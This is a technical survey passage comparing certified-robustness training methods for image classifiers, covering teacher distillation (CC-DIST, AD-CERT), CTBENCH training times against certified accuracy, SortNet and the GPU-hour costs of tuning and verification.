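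## Adding a robust teacher network: CC-DIST and AD-CERT

Networks trained only on adversarial attacks are accurate but almost impossible to certify. Two methods from 2026 use such a network to guide hybrid training through distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network whose weights are fixed. The student's loss includes a term for the distance between its outputs or internal values and the teacher's.

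### CC-DIST: matching internal features

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, adds a teacher to CC-IBP, the loss that mixes margins under attack with IBP bounds. Teacher and student are both CNN7 networks, and the student imitates the teacher's features, the 512 values that enter the last linear layer. For feature i, let tᵢ be the teacher's value on the clean image, aᵢ the student's value on the attacked image, and lᵢ and uᵢ the student's IBP bounds. CC-DIST mixes the attacked value with each bound, using the same α as CC-IBP:

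loᵢ = (1 − α) · aᵢ + α · lᵢ

hiᵢ = (1 − α) · aᵢ + α · uᵢ

CC-DIST loss = CC-IBP loss + β · Σ max((loᵢ − tᵢ)², (hiᵢ − tᵢ)²)

De Palma sets β to 5 divided by the number of features, so the added term is five times the average over features.

In an invented example, a feature has a value of 1 on the attacked image, IBP bounds of 0 and 21, and a teacher value of 1.5. With α = 0.01, lo is 0.99, hi is 1.20, and the larger squared distance is 0.26, so the student reduces this term mainly by moving its attacked value towards the teacher's. With α = 0.5, hi is 11 and the larger squared distance is about 90, so the student reduces the term mainly by tightening its upper bound.

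The distillation term uses the same α as the classification loss. The last layer is linear, so CC-IBP's mixed margins can be calculated directly from the lo and hi values. The distillation term therefore acts on the same numbers that determine the classification loss.

De Palma's ablations suggest that this construction matters less than the teacher's robustness. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, CC-DIST certified 64.60% of test images. Matching only the attacked features gave 64.22%, and matching the student's clean features gave 64.50%. A teacher without adversarial training lowered certified accuracy to 62.52%, below the 63.50% that CC-IBP reached with no teacher. These are single runs, so the smaller differences could be noise.

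A more accurate teacher did not help either. On TinyImageNet, De Palma tried an 18-layer residual network with 50.90% natural accuracy, compared with 47.18% for the CNN7 teacher. Its student had 1.3 points less certified accuracy and 1.1 points less natural accuracy than the CNN7 teacher's student. The larger teacher trained for only 30 epochs and the CNN7 teacher for 100, so the test does not rule out a benefit from larger teachers.

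### AD-CERT: matching output probabilities

Melis, Martinez Del Rincon and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, start from MTL-IBP, the weighted average of attack loss and IBP loss, and replace only the attack loss:

AD-CERT loss = (1 − α) · KL(teacher on clean image ‖ student on attacked image) + α · IBP loss

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), where p is the teacher's class probabilities and q is the student's. It is zero only if p and q are equal. It has the same gradient as cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label.

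Ordinary cross-entropy always rewards a larger margin, but the KL divergence that replaces it in the attack term has a finite target. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 and a wrong class 0.1, the best margin between them is log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. Melis and colleagues argue that this makes the objective smoother. It may also help the bounds, since moderate margins allow smaller weights and therefore narrower intervals.

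At α = 0, AD-CERT equals the KL term rather than the attack loss, so it is not strictly an expressive loss. Changing α still moves training between an attack-based objective and IBP. When Melis and colleagues lowered α from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, natural accuracy rose throughout, while certified accuracy rose and then dropped sharply, as with SABR and CC-IBP. If expressivity matters, being able to adjust the loss between an attack-based objective and IBP seems to matter more than its exact form at α = 0.

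### What a teacher adds to training

Both methods need everything that CC-IBP and MTL-IBP need, which is (M + 3)T per step. The teacher then classifies the clean image once. Its weights are fixed, so there is no backward pass, and the total is

(M + 3)T + F

where F is one forward pass through the teacher. CC-DIST can stop before the last layer, but that layer is so small in CNN7 that the saving is negligible. Melis and colleagues give (M + 2)T + F, following CTBENCH's lower count for MTL-IBP. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so F is about a third of T. That adds 3% to a step with eight attack steps and 8% to one with a single attack step.

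Training with a robust teacher still requires attacking the student. Melis and colleagues trained students to match a robust teacher's probabilities on clean images only, without any IBP term. At 2/255, the teacher withstood AutoAttack on 72.41% of images and the student on 30.72%. At 8/255, the teacher withstood it on 42.48% and the student on 0.52%.

The per-step formula also omits the training of the teacher itself. De Palma's teachers train with ten-step PGD, which takes 11T per step, for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 100 on TinyImageNet. De Palma timed everything on one Nvidia RTX 8000:

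| Setting | CC-IBP (s) | CC-DIST student (s) | Teacher (s) | Increase, student only | Increase with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 15,680 | 16,050 | 2,220 | 2% | 17% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 16,000 | 16,530 | 2,220 | 3% | 17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 52,460 | 54,320 | 34,700 | 4% | 70% |

Nearly all of the extra time thus goes into training the teacher, and its forward pass adds very little. One teacher can serve many student runs at the same radius, which spreads its training time across them. However, De Palma trained several candidate teachers with different weight penalties and numbers of epochs, and chose among them by the accuracy of the resulting students. The table covers only the chosen teachers.

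A longer schedule can make the teacher the larger part of the bill. The standard adversarial training in CTBENCH for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 lasts 240 epochs. At the speed De Palma measured, this would take about 17,800 seconds, more than training the student. Melis and colleagues compared such teachers with 30-epoch ones, using both PGD and a stronger variant called EDAC. All figures are percentages for 8/255:

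| Teacher | Epochs | Teacher: natural | Teacher: under AutoAttack | AD-CERT: certified | CC-DIST: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 240 | 78.71 | 35.93 | 35.21 | 33.75 |
| PGD | 30 | 76.14 | 42.55 | 35.61 | 34.81 |
| EDAC | 240 | 78.95 | 42.48 | 35.60 | 34.55 |
| EDAC | 30 | 73.55 | 41.99 | 35.84 | 34.68 |

Students of the 30-epoch teachers had higher certified accuracy than students of the longer-trained teachers, for both methods and both kinds of attack. The difference was over one percentage point for CC-DIST with PGD teachers. The short schedule also used a different optimiser and learning rate, so its length may not fully explain the improvement. An eighth of the epochs was enough to train the teacher on CIFAR-10, but De Palma found longer teacher training worthwhile on TinyImageNet.

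### Published results

The table gives the published accuracies in percent. The CC-IBP figures come from De Palma's own runs, with the same code as CC-DIST.

| Setting | CC-IBP: natural | CC-IBP: certified | CC-DIST: natural | CC-DIST: certified | AD-CERT: natural | AD-CERT: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.51 | 63.50 | 81.55 | 64.60 | 79.21 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.46 | 35.42 | 55.13 | 35.52 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
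| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.28 | 26.53 | 43.78 | 27.88 | 40.06 | 28.19 |

CC-DIST improves on CC-IBP in both natural and certified accuracy in all three settings, though the certified gain at 8/255 is only 0.1 points. The gains in the other two settings persist when averaged over six training runs. At 2/255, natural accuracy rises by 1.76 points and certified accuracy by 0.92, and on TinyImageNet they rise by 2.55 and 1.16 points. De Palma also reports gains from adding a teacher to SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R.

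However, better tuning can improve results as much as adding a teacher. De Palma's CC-IBP baseline on TinyImageNet has 2.7 points more natural accuracy than the original CC-IBP result and slightly higher certified accuracy, which De Palma attributes to a smaller α. Kaulen and colleagues found substantial undertuning in earlier published configurations, so a gain of one or two points over an older figure is weaker evidence of a teacher's value than a gain over the retuned baseline.

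AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of the three methods in every setting. Compared with CC-DIST, its certified accuracy is only 0.3 to 0.5 points higher, and its natural accuracy is 1.4 to 3.7 points lower. The two papers used different verifiers and time limits, up to 600 seconds per image for CC-DIST and 1,000 for AD-CERT, which could account for some of the difference in certified accuracy.

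### The controlled comparison

Melis and colleagues also trained both methods in CTBENCH's library with the same teacher, training procedure and verifier:

| Setting | Method | Natural | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 68.38 | 65.20 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-DIST | 81.04 | 69.97 | 59.80 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.49 | 36.46 | 35.60 |
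| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-DIST | 54.32 | 35.69 | 34.55 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 41.38 | 30.68 | 27.68 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-DIST | 43.79 | 32.66 | 23.57 |

CC-DIST's certified accuracy is 4.8, 1.0 and 4.3 points below its published values, while its natural accuracy hardly changes. At 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, the CC-DIST networks withstand AutoAttack more often than the AD-CERT ones, but they are harder to verify. At 2/255, CC-DIST's certified accuracy is ten points below its accuracy under attack, compared with three points for AD-CERT.

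The comparison is not fully neutral because both methods used the settings chosen for AD-CERT. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning and a different teacher might narrow the gap. They add that the two most important shared settings, α and the weight penalty, match those in De Palma's paper, which leaves the teacher as the main difference. Their results with four teachers at 8/255 show that the choice of teacher matters but does not fully explain the shortfall from CC-DIST's published 35.52%, since CC-DIST reached only 34.81% with the best teacher.

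The weight β is another possible cause. CC-DIST penalises squared distances between features, so the penalty depends on the scale of the teacher's features, and a β that suits one teacher may be too high for another. De Palma found that at 2/255, raising β above its best value continued to increase natural accuracy and accuracy under attack but made networks harder to verify. The CC-DIST networks in the controlled comparison fit this pattern fairly well, but testing the explanation would require retuning β for the new teacher.

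In De Palma's own experiments, however, matching outputs instead of features gave 63.65% certified accuracy at 2/255, almost a point less than CC-DIST. That variant kept the whole CC-IBP loss and added a KL term on the mixed margins, whereas AD-CERT replaces the attack loss. AD-CERT's advantage may therefore come from removing the ordinary labels from the attack term rather than from output matching itself. This is consistent with an ablation at 8/255, in which AD-CERT still reached 35.37% certified accuracy with a teacher that had no adversarial training, compared with 34.80% for CC-IBP in the same library.

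Repeated runs at 8/255 give the firmest evidence for AD-CERT. These are means and standard deviations over three random seeds, in percent:

| Method | Natural | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 53.76 ± 0.09 | 35.78 ± 0.15 |
| CC-DIST | 53.73 ± 0.54 | 34.68 ± 0.32 |
| MTL-IBP | 53.54 ± 0.68 | 35.05 ± 0.90 |

AD-CERT leads CC-DIST by 1.1 points, which is well beyond the variation between seeds, at least with these settings. It leads MTL-IBP by 0.7 points, which is less than MTL-IBP's standard deviation. CC-DIST's advantage in natural accuracy disappears.

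### AD-CERT's training times

Melis and colleagues report training times of 26,600 seconds for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 15,900 seconds for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 89,700 seconds for TinyImageNet. Certification took longer than training in all three settings. These times presumably exclude training the teachers, since two of the three teachers were existing CTBENCH networks.

These times come from a partition of an Nvidia A100 with 40 GB of memory and only some of the card's computing units. They can't be compared directly with times from a whole card of another type, and no single factor would convert between them. Compared with De Palma's times for the CC-DIST student on an RTX 8000, AD-CERT took 1.7 times as long at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet but slightly less time at 8/255, although the two methods nominally require the same amount of computation for equal M.

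The number of attack steps may also differ. Both methods use eight-step attacks at 2/255, but Melis and colleagues reused CTBENCH's MTL-IBP settings. If these included the three restarts that Mao and colleagues used at that radius, M was 24 and a training step required 27T + F instead of 11T + F.

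## Measured training time against certified accuracy

The nominal compute per training step doesn't reflect how efficiently a graphics card runs each operation, and training times in different papers are usually measured on different cards. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues trained IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP in one library, using the same type of card for every method within a setting. Their measurements are the best available basis for comparing these methods' training times with their certified accuracy.

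### The CTBENCH set-up

Every method trains CNN7 with a loss of the same form:

loss = (1 − w) · loss on the clean image + w · robust loss + penalties

The robust loss differs between methods. SABR, for example, computes it on a small box. The weight w lies between 0.7 and 1. The penalties are one on the absolute size of the weights and, during the ramp-up, the terms from Shi and colleagues. Within a setting, all six methods use the same batch size, learning rate and number of epochs. CIFAR-10 training takes 160 epochs at 2/255 and 240 at 8/255, and TinyImageNet training takes 160. The perturbation radius ramps up during roughly the first half of each run.

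Mao and colleagues tuned both w and the weight penalty, along with most of the settings specific to each method. To certify an image, they tried plain intervals first, then CROWN-IBP's linear bounds, and finally the branch-and-bound verifier MN-BaB, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

CTBENCH corrects a flaw in how several earlier implementations handled batch normalisation. The mean and variance they used changed within a single training step, so the attack and the weight update acted on slightly different networks. CTBENCH sets the mean and variance once per batch, from the clean images, and uses them for the attack, the bounds and the loss.

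Earlier papers typically trained with three random seeds and published the best result. The main CTBENCH results use one fixed seed for every method, and separate runs with three seeds give means and standard deviations.

The 2/255 and TinyImageNet networks were trained on an Nvidia L4, and the 8/255 networks on an RTX 2080 Ti. With the same network and batch size, one epoch of IBP on CIFAR-10 took about 75 seconds on the L4 and 46 on the RTX 2080 Ti, so times are comparable within a setting but not between the two cards. The published times have only two significant figures, so the ratios below could be off by several percent.

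### CIFAR-10 at 2/255

Accuracies are in percent, and the last column gives the difference from IBP in percentage points.

| Method | Training time (s) | Relative to IBP | Natural | Certified | Certified gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 12,000 | 1.0 | 67.49 | 55.99 | – |
| CROWN-IBP | 27,000 | 2.3 | 67.60 | 57.11 | +1.12 |
| SABR | 24,000 | 2.0 | 77.86 | 63.61 | +7.62 |
| TAPS | 110,000 | 9.2 | 74.44 | 61.27 | +5.28 |
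| STAPS | 45,000 | 3.8 | 77.05 | 64.21 | +8.22 |
| MTL-IBP | 36,000 | 3.0 | 78.82 | 64.41 | +8.42 |

Training with SABR takes twice as long as with IBP and adds 7.6 points of certified accuracy and 10.4 points of natural accuracy. MTL-IBP takes 12,000 seconds longer than SABR and certifies 80 more of the 10,000 test images. This small lead is uncertain because the mean certified accuracies over three seeds differ by less than 0.4 points, at 63.62% for SABR (standard deviation 0.22) and 64.00% for MTL-IBP (standard deviation 0.37). MTL-IBP's 1.1-point lead in natural accuracy is more reliable, with standard deviations below 0.3. The extra training time for MTL-IBP over SABR therefore mainly improves natural accuracy.

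STAPS matches MTL-IBP's certified accuracy to within the noise, but it takes a quarter longer and has lower natural accuracy. TAPS is a poor choice at this radius because it takes more than four times as long as SABR and has lower natural and certified accuracy. Its certified accuracy varies by only about 0.1 points between seeds.

### TinyImageNet at 1/255

| Method | Training time (s) | Relative to IBP | Natural | Certified | Certified gain |
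|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67,000 | 1.0 | 26.77 | 19.82 | – |
| CROWN-IBP | 200,000 | 3.0 | 28.44 | 22.14 | +2.32 |
| SABR | 110,000 | 1.6 | 30.58 | 20.96 | +1.14 |
| TAPS | 280,000 | 4.2 | 28.64 | 21.58 | +1.76 |
| STAPS | 330,000 | 4.9 | 30.63 | 22.31 | +2.49 |
| MTL-IBP | 150,000 | 2.2 | 35.97 | 27.73 | +7.91 |

MTL-IBP has the highest natural and certified accuracy, both by more than five points, and only IBP and SABR train faster. STAPS takes more than twice as long to train as MTL-IBP and gains less than a third as much certified accuracy. Seed variation can't explain differences this large, since no method's certified accuracy has a standard deviation above 0.42 points.

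Tuning can explain part of MTL-IBP's lead over SABR, because the SABR network that De Palma and colleagues retuned has a certified accuracy nearly five percentage points higher than the CTBENCH network's.

The 2/255 and TinyImageNet networks trained on the same type of card, so dividing each certified gain by the training time beyond IBP's gives figures that are comparable across both settings:

| Method | 2/255: points per extra hour | TinyImageNet: points per extra hour |
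|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| SABR | 2.29 | 0.10 |
| TAPS | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| STAPS | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| MTL-IBP | 1.26 | 0.34 |

SABR gains the most certified accuracy per hour at 2/255, and MTL-IBP gains the most on TinyImageNet. These rates are averages over all the training time beyond IBP, so they don't measure the gain from the last hours. At 2/255, going from SABR to MTL-IBP adds only 0.24 points per hour, or about 0.11 using the means over three seeds.

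### CIFAR-10 at 8/255

| Method | Training time (s) | Relative to IBP | Natural | Certified | Certified gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 11,000 | 1.0 | 48.51 | 35.28 | – |
| CROWN-IBP | 21,000 | 1.9 | 48.25 | 32.59 | −2.69 |
| SABR | 41,000 | 3.7 | 52.71 | 35.34 | +0.06 |
| TAPS | 33,000 | 3.0 | 49.96 | 35.25 | −0.03 |
| STAPS | 99,000 | 9.0 | 51.49 | 35.11 | −0.17 |
| MTL-IBP | 22,000 | 2.0 | 54.28 | 35.41 | +0.13 |

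No method gains more than 0.13 points of certified accuracy over IBP, or 13 test images. The order of the hybrids is mostly chance. STAPS has the lowest certified accuracy of the four in this table and the highest over three seeds:

| Method | Natural, mean ± standard deviation | Certified, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 48.74 ± 0.23 | 34.99 ± 0.28 |
| SABR | 52.51 ± 0.38 | 34.97 ± 0.62 |
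| TAPS | 49.82 ± 0.28 | 34.89 ± 0.40 |
| STAPS | 51.46 ± 0.25 | 35.32 ± 0.25 |
| MTL-IBP | 53.72 ± 0.49 | 35.23 ± 0.18 |

The extra compute improves natural accuracy. MTL-IBP raises it from 48.51% to 54.28% with twice the training time, and the gain is still five points when averaged over three seeds. SABR gains 4.2 points with 3.7 times the training time, and STAPS gains 3.0 points with nine times.

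In the single-seed runs, the MTL-IBP network classifies 577 more unperturbed images correctly than the IBP network but is provably robust on only 13 more. Nearly all the additional correct answers therefore lack a robustness guarantee. They are useful in a system that mostly receives unperturbed images, but of little use to someone who relies only on certified answers.

A stronger verifier would hardly change this result. The MTL-IBP network withstands attack on 36.02% of the images, and the verifier fails to certify only 61 of these. At 2/255, there are 328 such uncertified images. Certified accuracy at 8/255 can thus rise substantially only if training makes the network robust on more images. CNN7 may be capable of this, since the EDAC-trained CNN7 withstands AutoAttack on 42.48% of the images.

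### Nominal and measured ratios

Mao and colleagues list both cost formulas and measured times, so we can check one against the other. The table divides each method's cost by that of IBP. The nominal values use the attack settings stated for CTBENCH and omit the clean-image term, which adds one T in a few of the runs. For MTL-IBP with a single-step attack, the lower value is for no restarts and the higher is for three. The table includes PGD training for reference.

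| Method | 2/255: nominal | 2/255: measured | 8/255: nominal | 8/255: measured | TinyImageNet: nominal | TinyImageNet: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 12.5 | 2.3 | 15.5 | 5.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| SABR | 13 | 2.0 | 16 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| MTL-IBP | 13.5 | 3.0 | 2–3 | 2.0 | 2–3 | 2.2 |
| STAPS | 28 | 3.8 | 34 | 9.0 | 19 | 4.9 |
| TAPS | 124 | 9.2 | 18 | 3.0 | 16 | 4.2 |

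The formulas are fairly accurate when there are few attack steps. With 24 or 30 steps, their estimates are far too high. They predict that SABR takes 13 or 16 times as long as IBP, but the measured ratios are 2.0 and 3.7.

Most of the gap probably arises because an attack step is much faster, relative to an IBP step, than the formulas assume. They assume it takes half as long (T against 2T). In the attack ablation by De Palma and colleagues, each attack step added only about a ninth of the time of a run without an attack at 2/255, and about an eighth at 8/255. At those rates, 24 steps would bring the total to 3.7 times the attack-free time, and 30 steps to 4.6 times. SABR's measured ratios are still lower, but at 2/255 the discrepancy shrinks from a factor of more than six to less than two.

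Part of this difference in speed probably arises because attack steps skip the weight gradients and IBP training adds penalty terms. IBP training in CTBENCH also needs a pass over the clean images to set the batch normalisation statistics, and interval arithmetic uses many small operations, which may run less efficiently on a graphics card than an ordinary pass does. Mao and colleagues do not break down the times, so the size of each effect is unknown.

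Faster attack steps cannot fully explain the differences in training time. SABR runs a PGD attack and then IBP, so with the same attack it should always take longer than PGD training. It did take longer on TinyImageNet (110,000 seconds against 100,000), but it took less time at 2/255 (24,000 against 28,000) and at 8/255 (41,000 against 64,000). The attacks in the two kinds of run must therefore have done different amounts of work. For example, SABR's code might use a weaker attack while the radius is rising, or skip restarts for images on which an earlier attempt has already succeeded.

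The EDAC times also cast doubt on the number of attack steps used at 2/255. EDAC training took about twice as long as PGD training at 8/255, on TinyImageNet and in both MNIST settings, but 4.6 times as long at 2/255. If it had taken twice as long there too, PGD training would have taken about 65,000 seconds, or 5.4 times as long as IBP training, which is close to the PGD-to-IBP ratio at 8/255. One explanation is that the PGD run at 2/255 used fewer steps than the stated eight with three restarts.

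Restarts may also explain why MTL-IBP has two possible values. At 8/255, its measured ratio of 2.0 equals the nominal value for one step without restarts. This suggests that the single-step attack ran only once per image, but the evidence is weak because three fast attack steps could produce nearly the same ratio.

### TAPS with 200 classes

The TAPS formula, 2t + K(M + 1)(T − t), looks incompatible with training on TinyImageNet in 280,000 seconds, or just over three days. With K = 200 classes and M = 3 attack steps, it multiplies the time for the second part by 800. If that part took up half of a pass, a training step would take about 400T, or 200 times as long as an IBP step, and training would last about five months.

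In the CTBENCH configuration, however, the second part contains only the two fully connected layers, which take up about 4% of a pass. This lowers the nominal compute to 33T, or 16 times that of IBP.

The estimated cost falls further if the CTBENCH library, like the original TAPS algorithm, uses only the IBP loss during the ramp-up. Half of the 160 epochs then cost 2T per step, and the average over the run is about nine times the cost of IBP, compared with a measured ratio of 4.2. The remaining factor of two is plausible given how fast attack steps are elsewhere. Fully connected layers can also process the attacks for all classes and images as a few large matrix multiplications, which graphics cards handle efficiently.

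The same schedule would explain why TAPS trained faster than SABR at 8/255, even though it nominally needs more computation per step (36T against 32T). With IBP alone for the first 120 of 240 epochs, TAPS averages 19T per step.

### Times collected from different papers

Before CTBENCH, the main source for comparing training times was a list in *Expressive Losses*. De Palma and colleagues measured their own methods on a Titan V and copied the other times from the original papers. All the times listed for STAPS are actually TAPS times. The table below corrects this and adds the STAPS times that Mao and colleagues published. All times are in seconds.

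| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | – | 9,510 | 35,300 |
| CROWN-IBP | 91,300 | 52,300 | 36,700 |
| COLT | 139,000 | 34,800 | – |
| AdvIBP | 528,000 | 528,000 | – |
| IBP-R | – | 5,890 | – |
| SABR | – | 26,400 | – |
| TAPS | 141,000 | 27,000 | 306,000 |
| STAPS | 47,600 | 48,700 | 862,000 |
| CC-IBP | 17,700 | 17,200 | 65,800 |
| MTL-IBP | 17,600 | 17,000 | 65,600 |
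| SortNet | 40,400 | 40,400 | 156,000 |

In the uncorrected list, STAPS takes eight times as long as MTL-IBP at 2/255. The ratio is 2.7 with the correct STAPS time and 1.25 in CTBENCH. The size of the second part accounts for the difference between 8 and 2.7, since TAPS attacked five ReLU layers at this radius and STAPS only one.

Restarts could account for most of the remaining difference. For MTL-IBP, De Palma and colleagues used eight attack steps, while the stated CTBENCH settings repeat the eight steps three times. Their ablation implies 1,030 seconds per step, so 16 more steps would raise MTL-IBP's time from 17,600 to about 34,000 seconds. STAPS would then take 1.4 times as long as MTL-IBP, close to the CTBENCH ratio. This estimate is rough because the STAPS time comes from an RTX 3090 and the MTL-IBP time from a Titan V.

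The clearest evidence for the effect of hardware comes from MTL-IBP training on TinyImageNet, which took De Palma and colleagues 65,600 seconds on the Titan V and 45,700 on an RTX 4070 Ti, a reduction of 30%. Some published comparisons show smaller differences between IBP-based methods, so a method can appear faster just because it was run on a newer card.

Scaling training times by GPU speed would not make the CTBENCH times comparable with those from the original experiments, because moving to the CTBENCH set-up slowed one method and sped up another. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP took 2.3 times as long in CTBENCH as in the original experiments, with 160 epochs in both cases. STAPS with one ReLU layer in the second part of the network took slightly less time in CTBENCH (330,000 seconds instead of 351,000), despite training for twice as many epochs and on larger image crops. One possible reason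 for the shorter STAPS time is a weaker attack in the CTBENCH version.

The two sources differ even on CROWN-IBP, which has no attack. On TinyImageNet, it took only 4% longer than IBP in Shi and colleagues' measurements, but 3.0 times as long in CTBENCH. The CTBENCH ratios are more reliable for comparing methods, but they also come from one implementation and may change with better code.

### CROWN-IBP and SortNet

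Comparison with methods that train without attacks helps show whether the attack is worth its training time. One such method, CROWN-IBP, uses the extra compute for tighter bounds instead. On TinyImageNet it certifies 22.14% of images, compared with 20.96% for SABR and 21.58% for TAPS. But it takes 1.8 times as long to train as SABR, and its natural accuracy is two points lower. Its lead over SABR shrinks to about half a point when averaged over three seeds, and retuning SABR more than reverses it.

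CROWN-IBP does less well on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, it takes slightly longer to train than SABR, and its certified accuracy is 6.5 points lower. At 8/255, it takes nearly twice as long as IBP, and its certified accuracy is 2.7 points lower. Over three seeds, the gap at 8/255 is 2.5 points, with standard deviations below 0.3, so tighter bounds clearly produced a worse network here.

SortNet, an architecture from 2022, changes the network instead of the loss. It generalises networks built from ℓ∞-distance neurons, which output the largest difference between any input value and the corresponding weight. If every input moves by at most ε, that output also moves by at most ε. This holds through every layer, so each class score can change by at most ε and the margin between two classes by at most 2ε. An image is certifiably robust if the correct class leads every other by more than 2ε. Checking this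 takes one ordinary forward pass and no branch and bound.

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, SortNet has a certified accuracy of 40.39%, five points higher than any CTBENCH method, and its natural accuracy is slightly higher than MTL-IBP's. SortNet's certified accuracy is even higher than the adversarial accuracy of the PGD-trained CNN7 in CTBENCH. SortNet's listed training time is 2.4 times that of MTL-IBP, but the two times were measured on different hardware.

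The advantage disappears at smaller radii, as these results collected by De Palma and colleagues show. All figures are percentages.

| Setting | SortNet: natural | SortNet: certified | MTL-IBP: natural | MTL-IBP: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.72 | 56.94 | 80.11 | 63.24 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84 | 40.39 | 53.35 | 35.44 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.69 | 18.18 | 37.56 | 26.09 |

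At 2/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is only about one point higher than the CTBENCH result for plain IBP, and on TinyImageNet it is lower. This is probably because SortNet's limit on how fast scores can change applies everywhere and does not loosen when the radius is small, whereas hybrid losses can adapt by giving the bounds less weight. SortNet's result at 8/255 shows that the plateau near 35% in CTBENCH is specific to CNN7 and these training methods rather than a general limit for the dataset.

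Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and derives a guarantee from how often they receive the same label. It needs neither bounds nor a special architecture, but the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. For a recent adaptive version, Mao and colleagues list certified accuracies of at most 51.98% at 2/255 and 14.57% at 8/255 across six noise levels. Even plain IBP has higher certified accuracy at both radii when an attacker may change every pixel value independently.

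ImageNet64 has 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images of 64 by 64 pixels. De Palma and colleagues trained MTL-IBP on it for a radius of 1/255 in 352,000 seconds, about four days, and reached 20.15% natural and 12.13% certified accuracy. CC-IBP took 326,000 seconds and reached 19.62% and 11.87%. SortNet's published figures are 658,000 seconds, 14.79% natural accuracy and 9.54% certified accuracy.

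## Tuning and verification costs outside the training step

The CTBENCH training times cover a single run with settings that Mao and colleagues had chosen beforehand. Anyone who applies a hybrid method to a new dataset has to find good settings, which can take hundreds of runs, and then verify the best networks. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues spent 237 hours of GPU time on the search and 1,315 hours on verifying ten networks.

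### Why one run is not enough

The weight on the bounds (α in MTL-IBP, λ in SABR) has the most obvious effect, and its useful range can be narrow. De Palma and colleagues found good compromises for Exp-IBP at 2/255 only in a small interval around α = 0.1. Because the best weight also depends on the verifier, researchers have to choose the verifier before tuning.

The other settings also affect certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues trained IBP networks at 2/255 with four strengths of the weight penalty, and certified accuracy ranged from 54.11% to 55.99%. This 1.9-point spread is more than twice the gap between SABR and MTL-IBP in their main results. Attack radius, number of attack steps, learning rate and ramp-up length can also change the result, and the best value of one often depends on the others.

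For MTL-IBP at 2/255, Mao and colleagues list seven values for the weight penalty, four for the weight of the robust loss, three for the training radius and three for α. A full grid has 7 · 4 · 3 · 3 = 252 combinations, close to the maximum of 250 evaluations that Kaulen and colleagues give for CTBENCH. At 36,000 seconds per run, 250 runs would take 104 days on one Nvidia L4, not counting verification. Mao and colleagues narrowed the grid by judgement where they could.

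Verification is often the tighter limit. Melis and colleagues tuned AD-CERT only lightly because complete verification took so much computation, and they adjusted α using measures that took less, such as the share of ReLUs that can switch state. On ImageNet64, De Palma and colleagues ran branch and bound only on networks with α of at least 0.05. They acknowledge that this favoured Exp-IBP, which needs a larger α than the other losses. Exp-IBP had the highest certified accuracy there, at 13.30%, compared with 12.13% for MTL-IBP.

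### A search for whole Pareto fronts

Most papers publish one configuration per method, and each configuration balances natural and certified accuracy differently. If one network has higher natural accuracy and another has higher certified accuracy, their results do not show which method is better. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared each method's Pareto front, the set of its configurations for which neither accuracy can rise without the other falling.

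The search for the fronts of IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP used Bayesian optimisation. After ten random trials, a statistical model predicted both accuracies for untried settings and estimated the uncertainty of those predictions. Each later trial used the settings with the largest expected gain in the area under the front. Each method had three 100-trial searches per benchmark, with different random seeds, for a total of 300 trials. SABR and MTL-IBP had 14 adjustable settings each, and IBP had 12. Each attack ran once per image, without the restarts used in CTBENCH.

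Complete verification of 300 networks was infeasible, so Kaulen and colleagues used three faster verifiers in each trial: interval bound propagation, then CROWN-IBP, then CROWN, which computes linear bounds for every layer. Each slower verifier ran only on images that the faster ones had failed to certify. They then ran the complete verifier α,β-CROWN on the networks on the resulting Pareto front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. If a front had more than five networks, they skipped near-duplicates.

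Verifiers that use little compute predict final certified accuracy well at 8/255 but less well at 2/255. Among the MTL-IBP networks that went on to complete verification, the rank correlation between CROWN's certified accuracy and the final certified accuracy was 0.98 at 8/255 and only 0.33 at 2/255. The low correlation may partly reflect selection, since it was measured among ten networks that were all good enough to reach the front. Still, the search at 2/255 may have discarded some networks that would have scored well under branch and bound.

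The compute totals are in hours on one Nvidia H100:

| Setting | Method | Search (h) | Networks verified | Verification (h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 96 | 11 | 226 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 318 | 10 | 752 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 227 | 11 | 1,590 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 237 | 10 | 1,315 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 159 | 13 | 494 |
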